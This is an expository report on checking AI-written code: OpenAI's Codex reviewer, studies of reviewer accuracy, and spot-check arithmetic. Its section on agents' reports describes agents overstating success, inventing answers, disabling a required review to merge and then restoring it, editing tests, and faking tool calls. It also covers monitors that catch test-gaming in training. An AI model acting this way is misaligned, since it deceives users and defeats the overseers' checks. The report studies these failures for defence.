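An AI reviewer checks every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories. The reviewer is part of Codex, the same model that writes much of the company's code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the reviewer works and how developers respond to it. The figures come from the OpenAI team that built it.

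### Reading more than the diff

Most earlier AI reviewers were given only the diff, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole repository and run code to check for a suspected problem. For example, if a change makes a function return prices in cents instead of dollars, the reviewer can look for an invoice program elsewhere that still treats them as dollars.

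OpenAI hired experienced engineers to judge AI reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious faults but also raised many false alarms. When it had the repository and could run code, it found more serious faults and raised fewer false alarms, and training it for review improved both results further. But the engineers' verdicts are imperfect. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, says that even they found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain.

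### Missing some faults to avoid false alarms

Developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time, so OpenAI chose to miss some faults in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as a formula:

*value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose a bug would take five hours to deal with later, checking the comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another half hour through distraction and lost trust. A comment with a 60% chance of being right is worth 3 − 0.25 − 0.2 = 2.55 hours. A comment that is certainly right about a spelling mistake but saves only six minutes is worth 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15 hours, so the reviewer should leave it out.

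This is sensible for ordinary bugs, but it can undervalue a minor shortcut that casts doubt on the agent's other work. Developers can give the reviewer project-specific instructions, so a team could ask it to report every suspected shortcut, however small.

OpenAI uses a different checker when it trains models to write code. Missing a fault during training rewards the model for faulty work, so OpenAI can accept more false alarms from that checker. The checker may also have extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real pull requests often has to guess what the developer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one checker for both jobs could make it bad at both. The coding model might learn to pass its checks with overcautious or artificial code, which would be harder to review.

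### What developers did with the comments

OpenAI's published percentages have different denominators:

| Out of | What OpenAI counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud | The reviewer made a comment | 36% |
| Comments on those pull requests | The author changed the code | 46% |
| Comments on people's pull requests | The author changed the code | 53% |
| Comments within OpenAI | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
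| Developers' reactions to comments | The reaction was positive | Over 80% |

One pull request can have several comments, so multiplying the first two figures would not give the share of Codex's pull requests that improved. The reviewer did not comment on the other 64% of pull requests, either because they were sound or because it missed a problem.

A code change is also only a rough sign that a comment was right. Codex often helps make the change, and a developer may accept a harmless suggestion to save time. Developers can wrongly dismiss good comments, too. Trębacz describes thinking some comments were mistaken, then realising only after an hour of investigation that Codex was right.

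Automated reviewers elsewhere have had less influence. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, where developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites a 40% resolution rate for comments by Google's AutoCommenter. These rates measure slightly different things, and OpenAI's staff may be unusually receptive to their own tool, but OpenAI's preference for fewer, more reliable comments probably also helps explain the difference.

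### Whether checking is cheaper than writing

Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking code can take much less computation than writing it. An agent may have to try many designs before it finds one that works, while a reviewer can use a single failing example to show that a change is wrong.

OpenAI tested the new reviewer on faults in its own code that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a large share of the serious ones, using a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But the test leaves out any fault that the earlier reviewer missed, and those may take more computation to find. The new reviewer also found fewer of the known faults in Codex's code than in people's, and reducing its computation lowered its performance more on Codex's code.

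A later experiment included faults that ordinary tests had missed. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude models 90 agent-written fixes for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but stronger tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. The models could write and run their own tests. Each reviewed every fix at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering:

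| Reviewer | Wrong fixes accepted, low effort | Wrong fixes accepted, high effort | Average cost of a review, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 8.6 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3.2 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 0.5 cents |

Checking was cheap, but even at the best setting the reviewers let through nearly half of the wrong fixes. Some of these failures may not be the reviewers' fault, because for 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked. Without those 32 fixes, the experiment could no longer show that extra effort helped.

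Checking a whole project is harder because approving it means ruling out every serious fault, while one failing example is enough to reject it. A database with 20 features has 190 possible pairs of features and 1,140 groups of three. A reviewer who suspects that grouping fails after a join, as in SpecBench's SQL database, can confirm it with one query, but a reviewer without that suspicion has to search the combinations.

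Reviewing one pull request at a time doesn't remove this problem. An agent might add grouping in March and joins in April, and each change could work on its own. A reviewer with access to the whole repository could find the conflict in April, but only if it tried the two features together. Trębacz and colleagues measured performance on individual changes, so their results support the claim much better for local faults than for faults between components.

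Checking a whole project is much cheaper with an oracle, as in Regehr's tests of Claude's C Compiler.

### Objections that a test can settle

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) investigated when an older or smaller model can check a stronger agent's work. An objection is groundable if the reviewer can settle it with an independent check, such as running a test. For example, "this function should reject the number 1 and doesn't" is groundable because anyone can test it, while "this fix looks incomplete" is too vague.

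Their example comes from Django. A search option called `isnull` was supposed to accept only `True` or `False`, and GPT-5.4 added a check like this:

```python
if value not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError("isnull must be True or False")
```

The check looks right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so 1 still gets through. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, accepted the fix in all five attempts when it saw only the bug report and the diff. Running the code with the number 1 would have shown that the fix fails.

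The main experiment used 154 of GPT-5.4's attempts to fix real bugs in ten Python projects. The projects' official tests, which the agent hadn't seen, showed that 101 attempts were faulty. In 76 of those, the agent had left out something the task required. Six models judged the attempts, and each could accept, reject or answer "uncertain". Each model voted five times on every attempt, and the majority decided.

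Guo and colleagues first gave the reviewers organised notes about what had changed and what might be missing, without checking whether the notes were right. They then added the results of the official tests. They used 32 attempts to choose how to present these results, and the other 122 to compare the reviewers:

| Reviewer | Faulty fixes rejected, with notes | Correct fixes rejected, with notes | Faulty fixes rejected, with test results | Correct fixes rejected, with test results |
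|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With only the notes, the reviewers could hardly tell good fixes from bad ones. Models that rejected more faulty fixes generally rejected more correct ones too. Larger models weren't consistently better. The number in each open model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

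The near-perfect scores in the last two columns overstate the reviewers' ability, because the reviewers could read the results of the same official tests that defined which fixes were correct. Guo and colleagues therefore treat these scores as an upper limit. Even with the test results, Qwen 2.5 72B rejected nearly half of the correct fixes, often claiming that the tests had failed while quoting a line showing that they had passed. When a test result is clear, an ordinary program should act on it without a model's interpretation.

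A separate experiment found that the weaker models could use a good objection but had trouble finding one. The researchers deleted one necessary branch from each of 15 correct fixes. Llama 3.1 8B noticed 7% of these omissions when given the organised notes, and 100% when the notes named the missing piece.

### Producing the checks automatically

People reviewing new work don't usually have a hidden set of official tests. Guo and colleagues therefore built an automatic system that works without them:

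1. It rejects a submission that changes no code.
2. It rejects a fix if an automatic inspection finds an error that the fix introduced.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a test for the requested behaviour. The system keeps the test only if the original code fails it for the right reason. It then accepts the fix if the new code passes and rejects it if the new code fails.
4. If there is still no decision, Llama 3.1 8B votes five times and may answer "uncertain".

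The rule requires each test to fail on the original code, because a test that already passes before the fix can't show that the fix did anything.

The researchers ran the system on 121 attempts by GPT-5.4. It reached a decision on 89% of them, and a third of its decisions were wrong. It rejected 76% of the faulty fixes and 66% of the correct ones. These rates imply that it accepted 19 fixes, of which only four were correct. Because 74% of the fixes were faulty, rejecting everything would have been right more often than the system was. The system therefore gave people almost no useful information about which fixes to trust.

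Most of the false rejections came from the small model in the last step. The generated tests did somewhat better. Of the fixes that failed a generated test, 82% were faulty, but only 30% of those that passed were correct. Some failures were unfair because a few tests checked for more than the task required and rejected even the official fix.

Letting a reviewer abstain can reduce its mistakes but leaves more work for people. The small model abstained on 13 of the 85 attempts that reached it. Guo and colleagues also tried GPT-4.1 as a reviewer that could search the project and run commands. On 40 of GPT-5.4's attempts, it decided 55% and got 36% of those decisions wrong, while the automatic system's error rate on the same 40 was 46%. On 20 attempts by Gemini, GPT-4.1 decided nine and got one wrong.

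A team could send only the undecided cases to people, but in this small trial that would have meant sending about half of all cases. Models also don't always abstain sensibly. When GPT-4.1 was given only the diffs, it answered "uncertain" for 126 of 137 submissions that contained no changes.

### Treating approval as proof

Trębacz says developers at OpenAI have begun to rely on the AI reviewer's approval as a sign that code is safe to release. Results from Shen and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how reliable such approval is. They calculate that stronger tests reject 16.7% of the Django fixes that pass the usual ones. Out of 1,000 passing fixes, 167 would be wrong, and Opus 5.5 at high effort would approve about 75 of those. If it also rejected 9% of the correct fixes, the average across all the models and settings, it would approve about 760 correct ones. About 9% of the approved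 fixes would still be wrong, compared with 17% before the review, so the review is useful but its approval is far from proof that a fix is correct.

Trębacz and colleagues reply that the reviewer is only one layer of protection. They report that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix, but they give no figures, and counts of bug fixes leave out shortcuts nobody has noticed.

A person who also reads the code might make up for the automated reviewer's mistakes. OpenAI tested this combination in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), using CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. Paid contractors planted subtle bugs in short programs written by ChatGPT. Other contractors then reviewed the programs, either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments. These human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent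 about 50 minutes on each review.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors working alone. Contractors who had its comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who didn't, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), contractors with CriticGPT's help did better than those without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But they were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they were better at removing imaginary bugs than at finding real ones it had missed.

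*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with less benefit. Twenty-nine developers did 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. Some started with a review by GPT-4, which had found 42% of the faults on average. Developers typically found half of the faults whether or not they had this review. With it, they reported more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. They also concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned, while unaided developers commented on a wider range of code.

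In a third version, the supposedly automatic review listed every planted fault. Developers kept nearly all of its comments but still saved no time, because they had to check each one. Tufano and colleagues suggest that people submit their own comments before seeing the AI's. This would preserve an independent search, but it would not reduce the amount of reading.

Both experiments used GPT-4, which is far weaker than current reviewers, and programs of at most a few hundred lines. Newer trials have mostly measured other things. *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with more than 200 engineers at Tata 1mg, an Indian healthcare company, in which the company's AI reviewer shortened review times. That is an improvement if people still find as many faults, but they may be checking less. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025),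 developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried two AI review tools at work. They generally preferred to see the AI's review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, seeing the AI's review first narrowed people's attention.

There seems to be no controlled trial of how many hidden faults people find in large projects when they use a current AI reviewer. In October 2026, Rahman and colleagues were still calling for controlled studies of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily.

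### Reviewers that share the author's mistakes

Liu's objection to Bun's port, that Claude reviewed its own code, applies to many other projects. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests that an AI had reviewed. In 84% of them, the product that wrote the code also produced at least one of the reviews. The writer and reviewer may still have been different models, because one product can run several.

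At OpenAI, Codex both writes and reviews code. Trębacz and colleagues monitor the risk that it will learn to write code that its own reviews don't flag. They compare how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes in code written by Codex and in code written by people, and conclude from the similar rates that the reviewer remains effective. But the comparison includes only problems that the reviewer comments on, so it leaves out faults that Codex misses both when writing and when reviewing.

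The problem could be worse when the same model also writes the tests, as Codex did for an OpenAI product that Lopopolo (2026) describes in *Harness engineering*.

Using a different model seems an obvious remedy, but its ability matters too. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models write programs for 116 contest problems and then review and correct them without running any code. These are the shares of programs that passed the hidden tests:

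| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own programs considerably when it reviewed them, so a model can catch many of its own mistakes. Claude improved GPT-5.5's programs more, but Claude was also the better programmer. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) similarly warns that LLM reviewers tend to find fault with correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse.

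*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews of 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code and tutorials, into which 150 errors had been planted. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability. Planted errors are also a weak test of shared blind spots, because Claude didn't make them.

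Monperrus's *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human reviewers, proposes approving a change only if several different models agree. Suppose two reviewers each accept 45% of wrong fixes and reject 9% of correct ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, requiring both to agree would let through only about 20% of wrong fixes but block about 17% of correct ones. If they make exactly the same mistakes, adding the second reviewer changes neither rate.

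Real models are probably somewhere in between. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, so adding reviewers from other companies may help less as models improve.

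## Agents' own reports and work records: overstated success, hidden shortcuts and disclosed defects

People who can't read an agent's code, or don't have time to, usually read the agent's summary instead. The agent may write that the feature is finished, the tests pass and a reviewer has approved the change. If any of that is false, readers may not find out until the software fails.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that agents given large, loosely specified tasks would skip the harder parts and then present a long list of accomplishments. If an agent's report had a limitations section, it might mention a missing part without making clear that the agent had simply left it out. When Greenblatt asked an agent directly whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

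This is mostly one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on tasks near the limit of their abilities. In April 2026, Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year.

### How often agents overstate their success

Greenblatt's post inspired a larger study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the Docent team at Transluce, an AI research lab. The team analysed about 8,600 records of real coding sessions. More than half came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of open-source developers' sessions with agents, and the rest came from Transluce's own work.

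The team looked for agents that oversold their work or evaded monitoring. An agent oversells its work if someone who read only its messages would think the work was more complete or better tested than the record shows. It evades monitoring if it weakens a check on its work without permission, for example by deleting a failing test or skipping a required review.

Claude Opus 5 served as the LLM judge for every session. Claude Fable had drafted the judge's instructions from informal descriptions and annotated examples, and people had edited them. The researchers tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, read cases that the judge rated severe, and compared its verdicts with their own labels on a small set. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. People reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

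A case counted as severe if the agent's behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a live service:

| Source of sessions | Behaviour | Sessions judged | Any case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce | Overselling | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Transluce | Monitor evasion | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

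Many of the cases were minor. One agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't see the page, which required a login. It had added the link and released the new version, so the link probably worked.

In a severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned feature, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each one and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as final. The user discovered this only because they couldn't remember being asked anything.

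Another agent wanted to merge a change into a repository that required an approving review. It switched off the requirement, merged the change and switched the requirement back on, so the repository's settings looked in order afterwards. It told the user only that the automated tests had passed and that it was merging.

The severe rates are probably more reliable than the overall ones, because the human checks focused on severe cases. The team doesn't report how often the final judge agreed with people, so the judge's error rate is unknown. The judge also had difficulty with omissions, and the team didn't measure laziness because it is hard to prove that an agent neglected something.

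The rates for monitor evasion also depend on how many checks agents had to evade. A session with no tests or review rules can't contain evasion, so the rate among sessions that had such checks must be higher than 14.7%. A single user accounted for 41 of the severe cases, nearly half, possibly because that user's project had unusually detailed review rules. Some users may also have been happy to skip the usual process; one kept giving work to an agent that repeatedly overrode the repository's protection.

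The rates in SWE-chat and Transluce differ greatly, which may be due to the users, tasks, rules or models, so neither set is a safe estimate for another team. Claude Opus 4.6 ran 78% of the SWE-chat sessions judged for overselling, and newer models may behave differently.

### What a trajectory shows that finished code does not

The agent that switched the review requirement off and on again left evidence in its trajectory, the record of its steps. A trajectory can also reveal where a piece of code came from. Suppose a company wants a function that estimates delivery times, based on its records of past deliveries. The tests expect 20.5 minutes for 5 kilometres and 29 minutes for 10. Two agents submit the same code:

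```python
def delivery_minutes(km):
    return 12 + 1.7 * km
```

Their trajectories are different:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the records of past deliveries | Opens the test file and reads the two expected answers |
| 2 | Finds the straight line that best fits the records | Finds the straight line through the two answers |
| 3 | Writes 12 and 1.7 into the function | Writes 12 and 1.7 into the function |
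| 4 | Runs the tests, which pass | Runs the tests, which pass |

Nobody could tell Agent A from Agent B by reading the code. But the passing tests are evidence that Agent A's formula works, because the agent didn't use them to choose the numbers. Agent B's formula was bound to pass, and nobody has compared it with a real delivery. Agents often need to open a test file to see what a test requires, so that isn't suspicious in itself, but copying the answers without doing the calculation is a problem.

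*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes seven kinds of behaviour that can lead to a pass without honest work. The team looked for them in the trajectories of one of its own models, which was fixing bugs in real projects as part of its training:

| Behaviour | Evidence in the trajectory | Share of runs | Runs with this behaviour that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
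| Retrieving a solution | Downloads the original fix and applies it | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | Searches the web for the exact title of the bug report | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history | Runs commands that look for the fix in other versions | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing for the grader | Keeps or changes code because of what hidden tests may check | 8.8% | 56.4% |
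| Fitting code to visible tests | Adds special cases for the tests' inputs or file names | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Changing what the tests expect | Weakens or skips tests, or edits the expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changing the testing system | Edits time limits, settings or the choice of tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Of all runs, 60.0% passed. Only retrieving a solution and looking up the fix were associated with a higher pass rate. The other behaviours may still have helped, because an agent may be more likely to tamper with tests when it is already failing. The Qwen team had also removed later versions from the projects' histories, so agents had less to find there.

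These percentages aren't rates of cheating. Programmers often search a project's history to find out why the code is the way it is, and an agent may do so for the same reason. To tell whether the agent cheated, someone has to look at what it found and how it used it.

### Monitoring trajectories during training

Trajectories sometimes include the model's written reasoning, which can reveal more than its commands. In an early demonstration in March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that their model often wrote plainly in its reasoning that it intended to get around the tests. A weaker model that read this reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions. However, training a model against such a monitor is risky because the model may learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

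The monitor in *The Verification Horizon* relies mainly on what the agent did: its commands, its internet use, the files it opened and edited, and its final changes. If these match a known shortcut, such as opening the page that contains the original fix, the model receives a lower reward for that run. Another agent regularly reads a selection of recent trajectories to find new kinds of shortcut to add to the list.

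The Qwen team compared a model trained with this monitor and one trained without it. These are the averages for three versions of SWE-bench, with the total pass rates calculated from the team's figures:

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

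The model trained without the monitor looked better on test results alone, but the model trained with it passed 50% more tasks without a detected shortcut. This suggests that the monitored model had learned to do more of the work itself.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the same monitor that was used in training was also used to judge which passes were clean. The model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect. Regularly adding new patterns reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A more convincing test would have people read a random sample of the trajectories the monitor cleared.

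### Giving agents a way to report faulty tests

EvilGenie's results suggested that some reward hacking begins with a faulty test. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested whether agents would report the fault if they had an approved way to do so.

The experiment used nine EvilGenie problems with known faults in their tests. One requires a pair of numbers with a certain property. Under its instructions, any valid pair is correct, but the test accepts only one pair for each input. One of the expected numbers, 20250126, is the date of the contest, so no method of solving the problem would produce it.

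Eight models attempted each problem five times under each of five conditions, for 1,800 runs in total. The baseline condition included no instructions about reward hacking. The other four conditions added a tool for sending a report to a human reviewer, a written policy that banned practices such as editing tests, both the tool and the policy, or a short instruction not to hack.

| Condition | Runs | Runs with reward hacking | Runs in which the agent used the reporting tool | Runs with a correct solution |
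|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 360 | 23.6% | Not available | 50.6% |
| Reporting tool | 360 | 15.0% | 16.4% | 53.6% |
| Written policy | 360 | 9.7% | Not available | 53.1% |
| Tool and policy | 360 | 5.3% | 26.4% | 52.5% |
| Short instruction | 360 | 16.9% | Not available | 50.3% |

The tool and policy together worked best, and agents solved about as many problems as before. They didn't seem to be using reports as an excuse to give up. With both in place, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sent the most reports, used the tool in 24 runs and also submitted a correct solution in 10 of them.

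The reports were also accurate. GPT-4o compared 154 reports with a list of known faults and marked 153 as identifying the real fault. In the problem with the contest date, Claude Fable 5 explained that the test accepted only one arbitrary answer, described how it had confirmed that its own answers were valid, and proposed a test that would check the property directly. A person could act on that report without reading the agent's code.

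Without the tool, agents rarely mentioned in their submitted answers the faults they had noticed. Across all 1,800 runs, agents expressed a concern about the tests 797 times in their reasoning or code comments, but only 213 times in their submitted answers. Most of those 213 came from runs with the tool, which invited agents to note the problem in their submission.

The experiment doesn't show that a reporting tool alone is enough. Gomez's instructions also told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, and this encouragement may explain part of the reduction in hacking. Two Gemini models did all the hacking that remained when agents had both the tool and the policy. Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked slightly more often with only the tool or only the policy than with neither.

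Nine contest problems are also a narrow basis for predicting what agents will do in large projects. Gomez included only models that had hacked in at least 8% of their baseline runs, then measured improvement against those same runs. This probably exaggerates the improvement a little, because some models may have hacked more than usual in those runs by chance.

### Judging what the agent did or what it submitted

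Gomez used an act-based definition of reward hacking. A run counted as reward hacking if the agent hard-coded an answer or changed a test file, even if its final code was correct. An outcome-based definition would depend only on whether the submitted code solved the problem.

The choice matters because most agents that edited the tests had solved the problem. Agents edited the tests in 95 runs across the first four conditions, and the final code was correct in 70 of them. Typically, an agent had found a valid answer that the test rejected, so it changed the test. In another 10 runs, the code was wrong and passed only because of the edit. In the remaining 15, the code was wrong and still failed, or Gomez couldn't determine whether it was correct.

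An LLM judge flagged just 2 of the 95 runs when it read only the final code, which contained no sign that the agent had edited a test. The agents mentioned the edit only three times in their submitted answers.

Gomez's figures allow a recount that leaves out test edits when the code was correct:

| Condition | Hacking by Gomez's definition | Hacking without those edits |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.6% | 15.3% |
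| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| Short instruction | 16.9% | 7.8% |

Combining the tool and the policy still works best, removing about three quarters of the hacking. But the short instruction now looks better than the reporting tool alone. Agents given the instruction hard-coded fewer answers. They edited more tests, but their code was correct in most of those cases.

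A user who only wants a working program may prefer the outcome-based count. A team that has to maintain the program also has good reason to care about the edits, because the altered tests stay in the project and later developers may trust them without knowing that an agent changed them. Agents need to disclose even sensible corrections to tests so that someone can check them.

The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. SpecBench counted the SQL database as reward hacking because it failed the held-out tests, although the agent had not stored answers or touched the tests. An act-based definition like Gomez's would not have counted it. A team therefore needs evidence about both the finished program and how the agent produced it.

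### What to ask an agent to hand over

A reviewer can ask for several things besides a summary. Most of them can be checked independently:

| What to ask for | How to check it without trusting the agent |
|---|---|
| The commands that run the tests | Run them on a clean copy of the project, and ignore any results the agent has pasted into its report |
| A list of changes to tests and their settings | Compare the files with a copy that the agent couldn't edit |
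| Any approvals the change has received | Look up who gave them, and check whether anyone changed the approval rules |
| The source of any unexplained numbers or stored answers | Work them out again from that source |
| The trajectory | Get it from a log that the agent couldn't alter |
| Unfinished work, untested claims and suspected faults in the tests | Investigate each item, though the list may be incomplete |

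Comparing the test files takes especially little work. Gomez computed a fingerprint of each file before and after the run, which revealed every edit without anyone reading the code.

The trajectory is much less useful if the agent can write to it. Gomez cites METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. METR estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained deliberately faked tool calls. If a separate system keeps the log, reviewers can confirm which commands ran and what they returned, but not whether the agent's written reasoning is honest.

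Trajectories can also be too long for a person to read. A team can search them automatically for events such as edits to tests or downloads of a published fix, and have a person read the steps around each one. A model can look for less obvious shortcuts, although the models tested as judges on TRACE's trajectories often missed them or raised false alarms.

Reading the agent's summary last is safer. Greenblatt found that misleading write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that an agent had succeeded, occasionally even when the reviewers had been told exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the review more lenient, so a person should write those instructions.

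The list of unfinished work is the hardest item to check, because it doesn't show what the agent left off it. A reviewer can compare the list with the original request and ask the agent whether it completed each part. The reviewer can then look at any part the agent admits skipping, but still has to test the most important parts even if the agent says everything is finished.

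## Spot-checking a 100,000-line project: a worked calculation

A reviewer who doesn't want to rely on the agent's report can read a sample of the code and use it to judge the rest. Many developers have little choice but to sample. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code.

Suppose, for illustration, that agents have written a project of 1,000 files, each 100 lines long. A reviewer picks 100 files at random and reads them at the 400 lines an hour assumed earlier, which takes 25 hours. Reading the whole project would take 250.

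### The chance of finding a bad file

Call a file bad if it contains a shortcut, such as a stub or a special case for a test. Let K be the number of bad files, and s the chance that the reviewer recognises a bad file when reading it. Each bad file has a 10% chance of being in the sample, so the reviewer catches any particular one with probability 0.1 × s. The chance of missing all K of them is about (1 − 0.1s)^K, which gives:

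*chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.1s)^K*

If s is 0.6 and there is one bad file, the chance is 1 − 0.94, or 6%. If there are twenty, it is 1 − 0.94^20, or 71%.

| Bad files among the 1,000 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.6 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 27% | 41% |
| 10 | 26% | 46% | 65% |
| 20 | 46% | 71% | 88% |
| 50 | 78% | 95% | 99% |

A spot check is therefore better at detecting repeated reward hacking than a single instance. It would almost certainly catch an agent that stubbed out every twentieth file, but it would probably miss one that stubbed out only the password check.

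Vets use the same formula. *Comparison of Alternative Meat Inspection Regimes for Pigs From Non-Controlled Housing* applies it to tuberculosis in Danish pigs and shows how easily s can be overestimated. Inspectors using the traditional method notice about 70% of tuberculosis lesions, but only about half of infected pigs have any. Many lesions are in the gut, where the authorities don't count them as suspicious, and a laboratory has to confirm the rest. Multiplying the study's average figures gives inspection only about a 14% chance of identifying an infected pig.

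A code reviewer's s is also a product of three probabilities. The shortcut has to be visible in the file, and the reviewer has to notice the odd code and recognise it as a shortcut. If those probabilities are 80%, 80% and 95%, s is about 0.6.

### Reading more files or reading more slowly

The chance of success depends on the share of files read multiplied by s. These are the hours needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad file:

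| Bad files | Hours if s = 1 | Hours if s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 238 | Not possible |
| 5 | 113 | 188 |
| 20 | 35 | 58 |
| 50 | 15 | 24 |

With one bad file and an s of 0.6, even reading the whole project gives only a 60% chance.

Slowing down may not help. At 200 lines an hour, the reviewer reads 50 files in 25 hours. Even if slower reading raised s to 1, the chance of catching a particular bad file would fall from 6% to 5%. A reviewer who could raise s from 0.25 to 0.6 by slowing down would improve that chance slightly, from 2.5% to 3%.

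### Estimating s

The value of 0.6 is an assumption, but a team can estimate its own by planting faults. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested automated checks and AI reviewers of scientific code this way, using 65 planted defects and 69 changes with no planted defect. The changes without defects measure false alarms, since a reviewer that objects to everything would catch every defect. A rejection counts as a catch only if it identifies the defect, so rejecting a file over its formatting doesn't count as finding the stub in it. In a comparison of eight models, 295 of 308 rejections named the planted defect.

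A team could similarly mix 30 files containing planted shortcuts with some files that have none. If the reviewer recognised 18 of the 30, the estimate of s would be 0.6, but with so few files the true value could easily be 0.5. It could be lower still if the planted shortcuts were more obvious than an agent's own, or if the reviewer read more carefully than usual during the test.

No published study seems to have had people read a random sample of files from one agent-written project and then checked what they missed. *AIRA* (2026) audited 1,910 files from 135 repositories attributed to AI and 279 written by people, but it used an automatic scanner to compare the two groups. A spot check could usefully borrow its rule for checks that reviewers can't settle without running the code. Reviewers can mark these "unknown", and for the most important checks, an unknown counts as a failure until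 someone investigates. If a reviewer couldn't judge 15 of the 100 files, only 85 would count as read.

### What a clean sample proves

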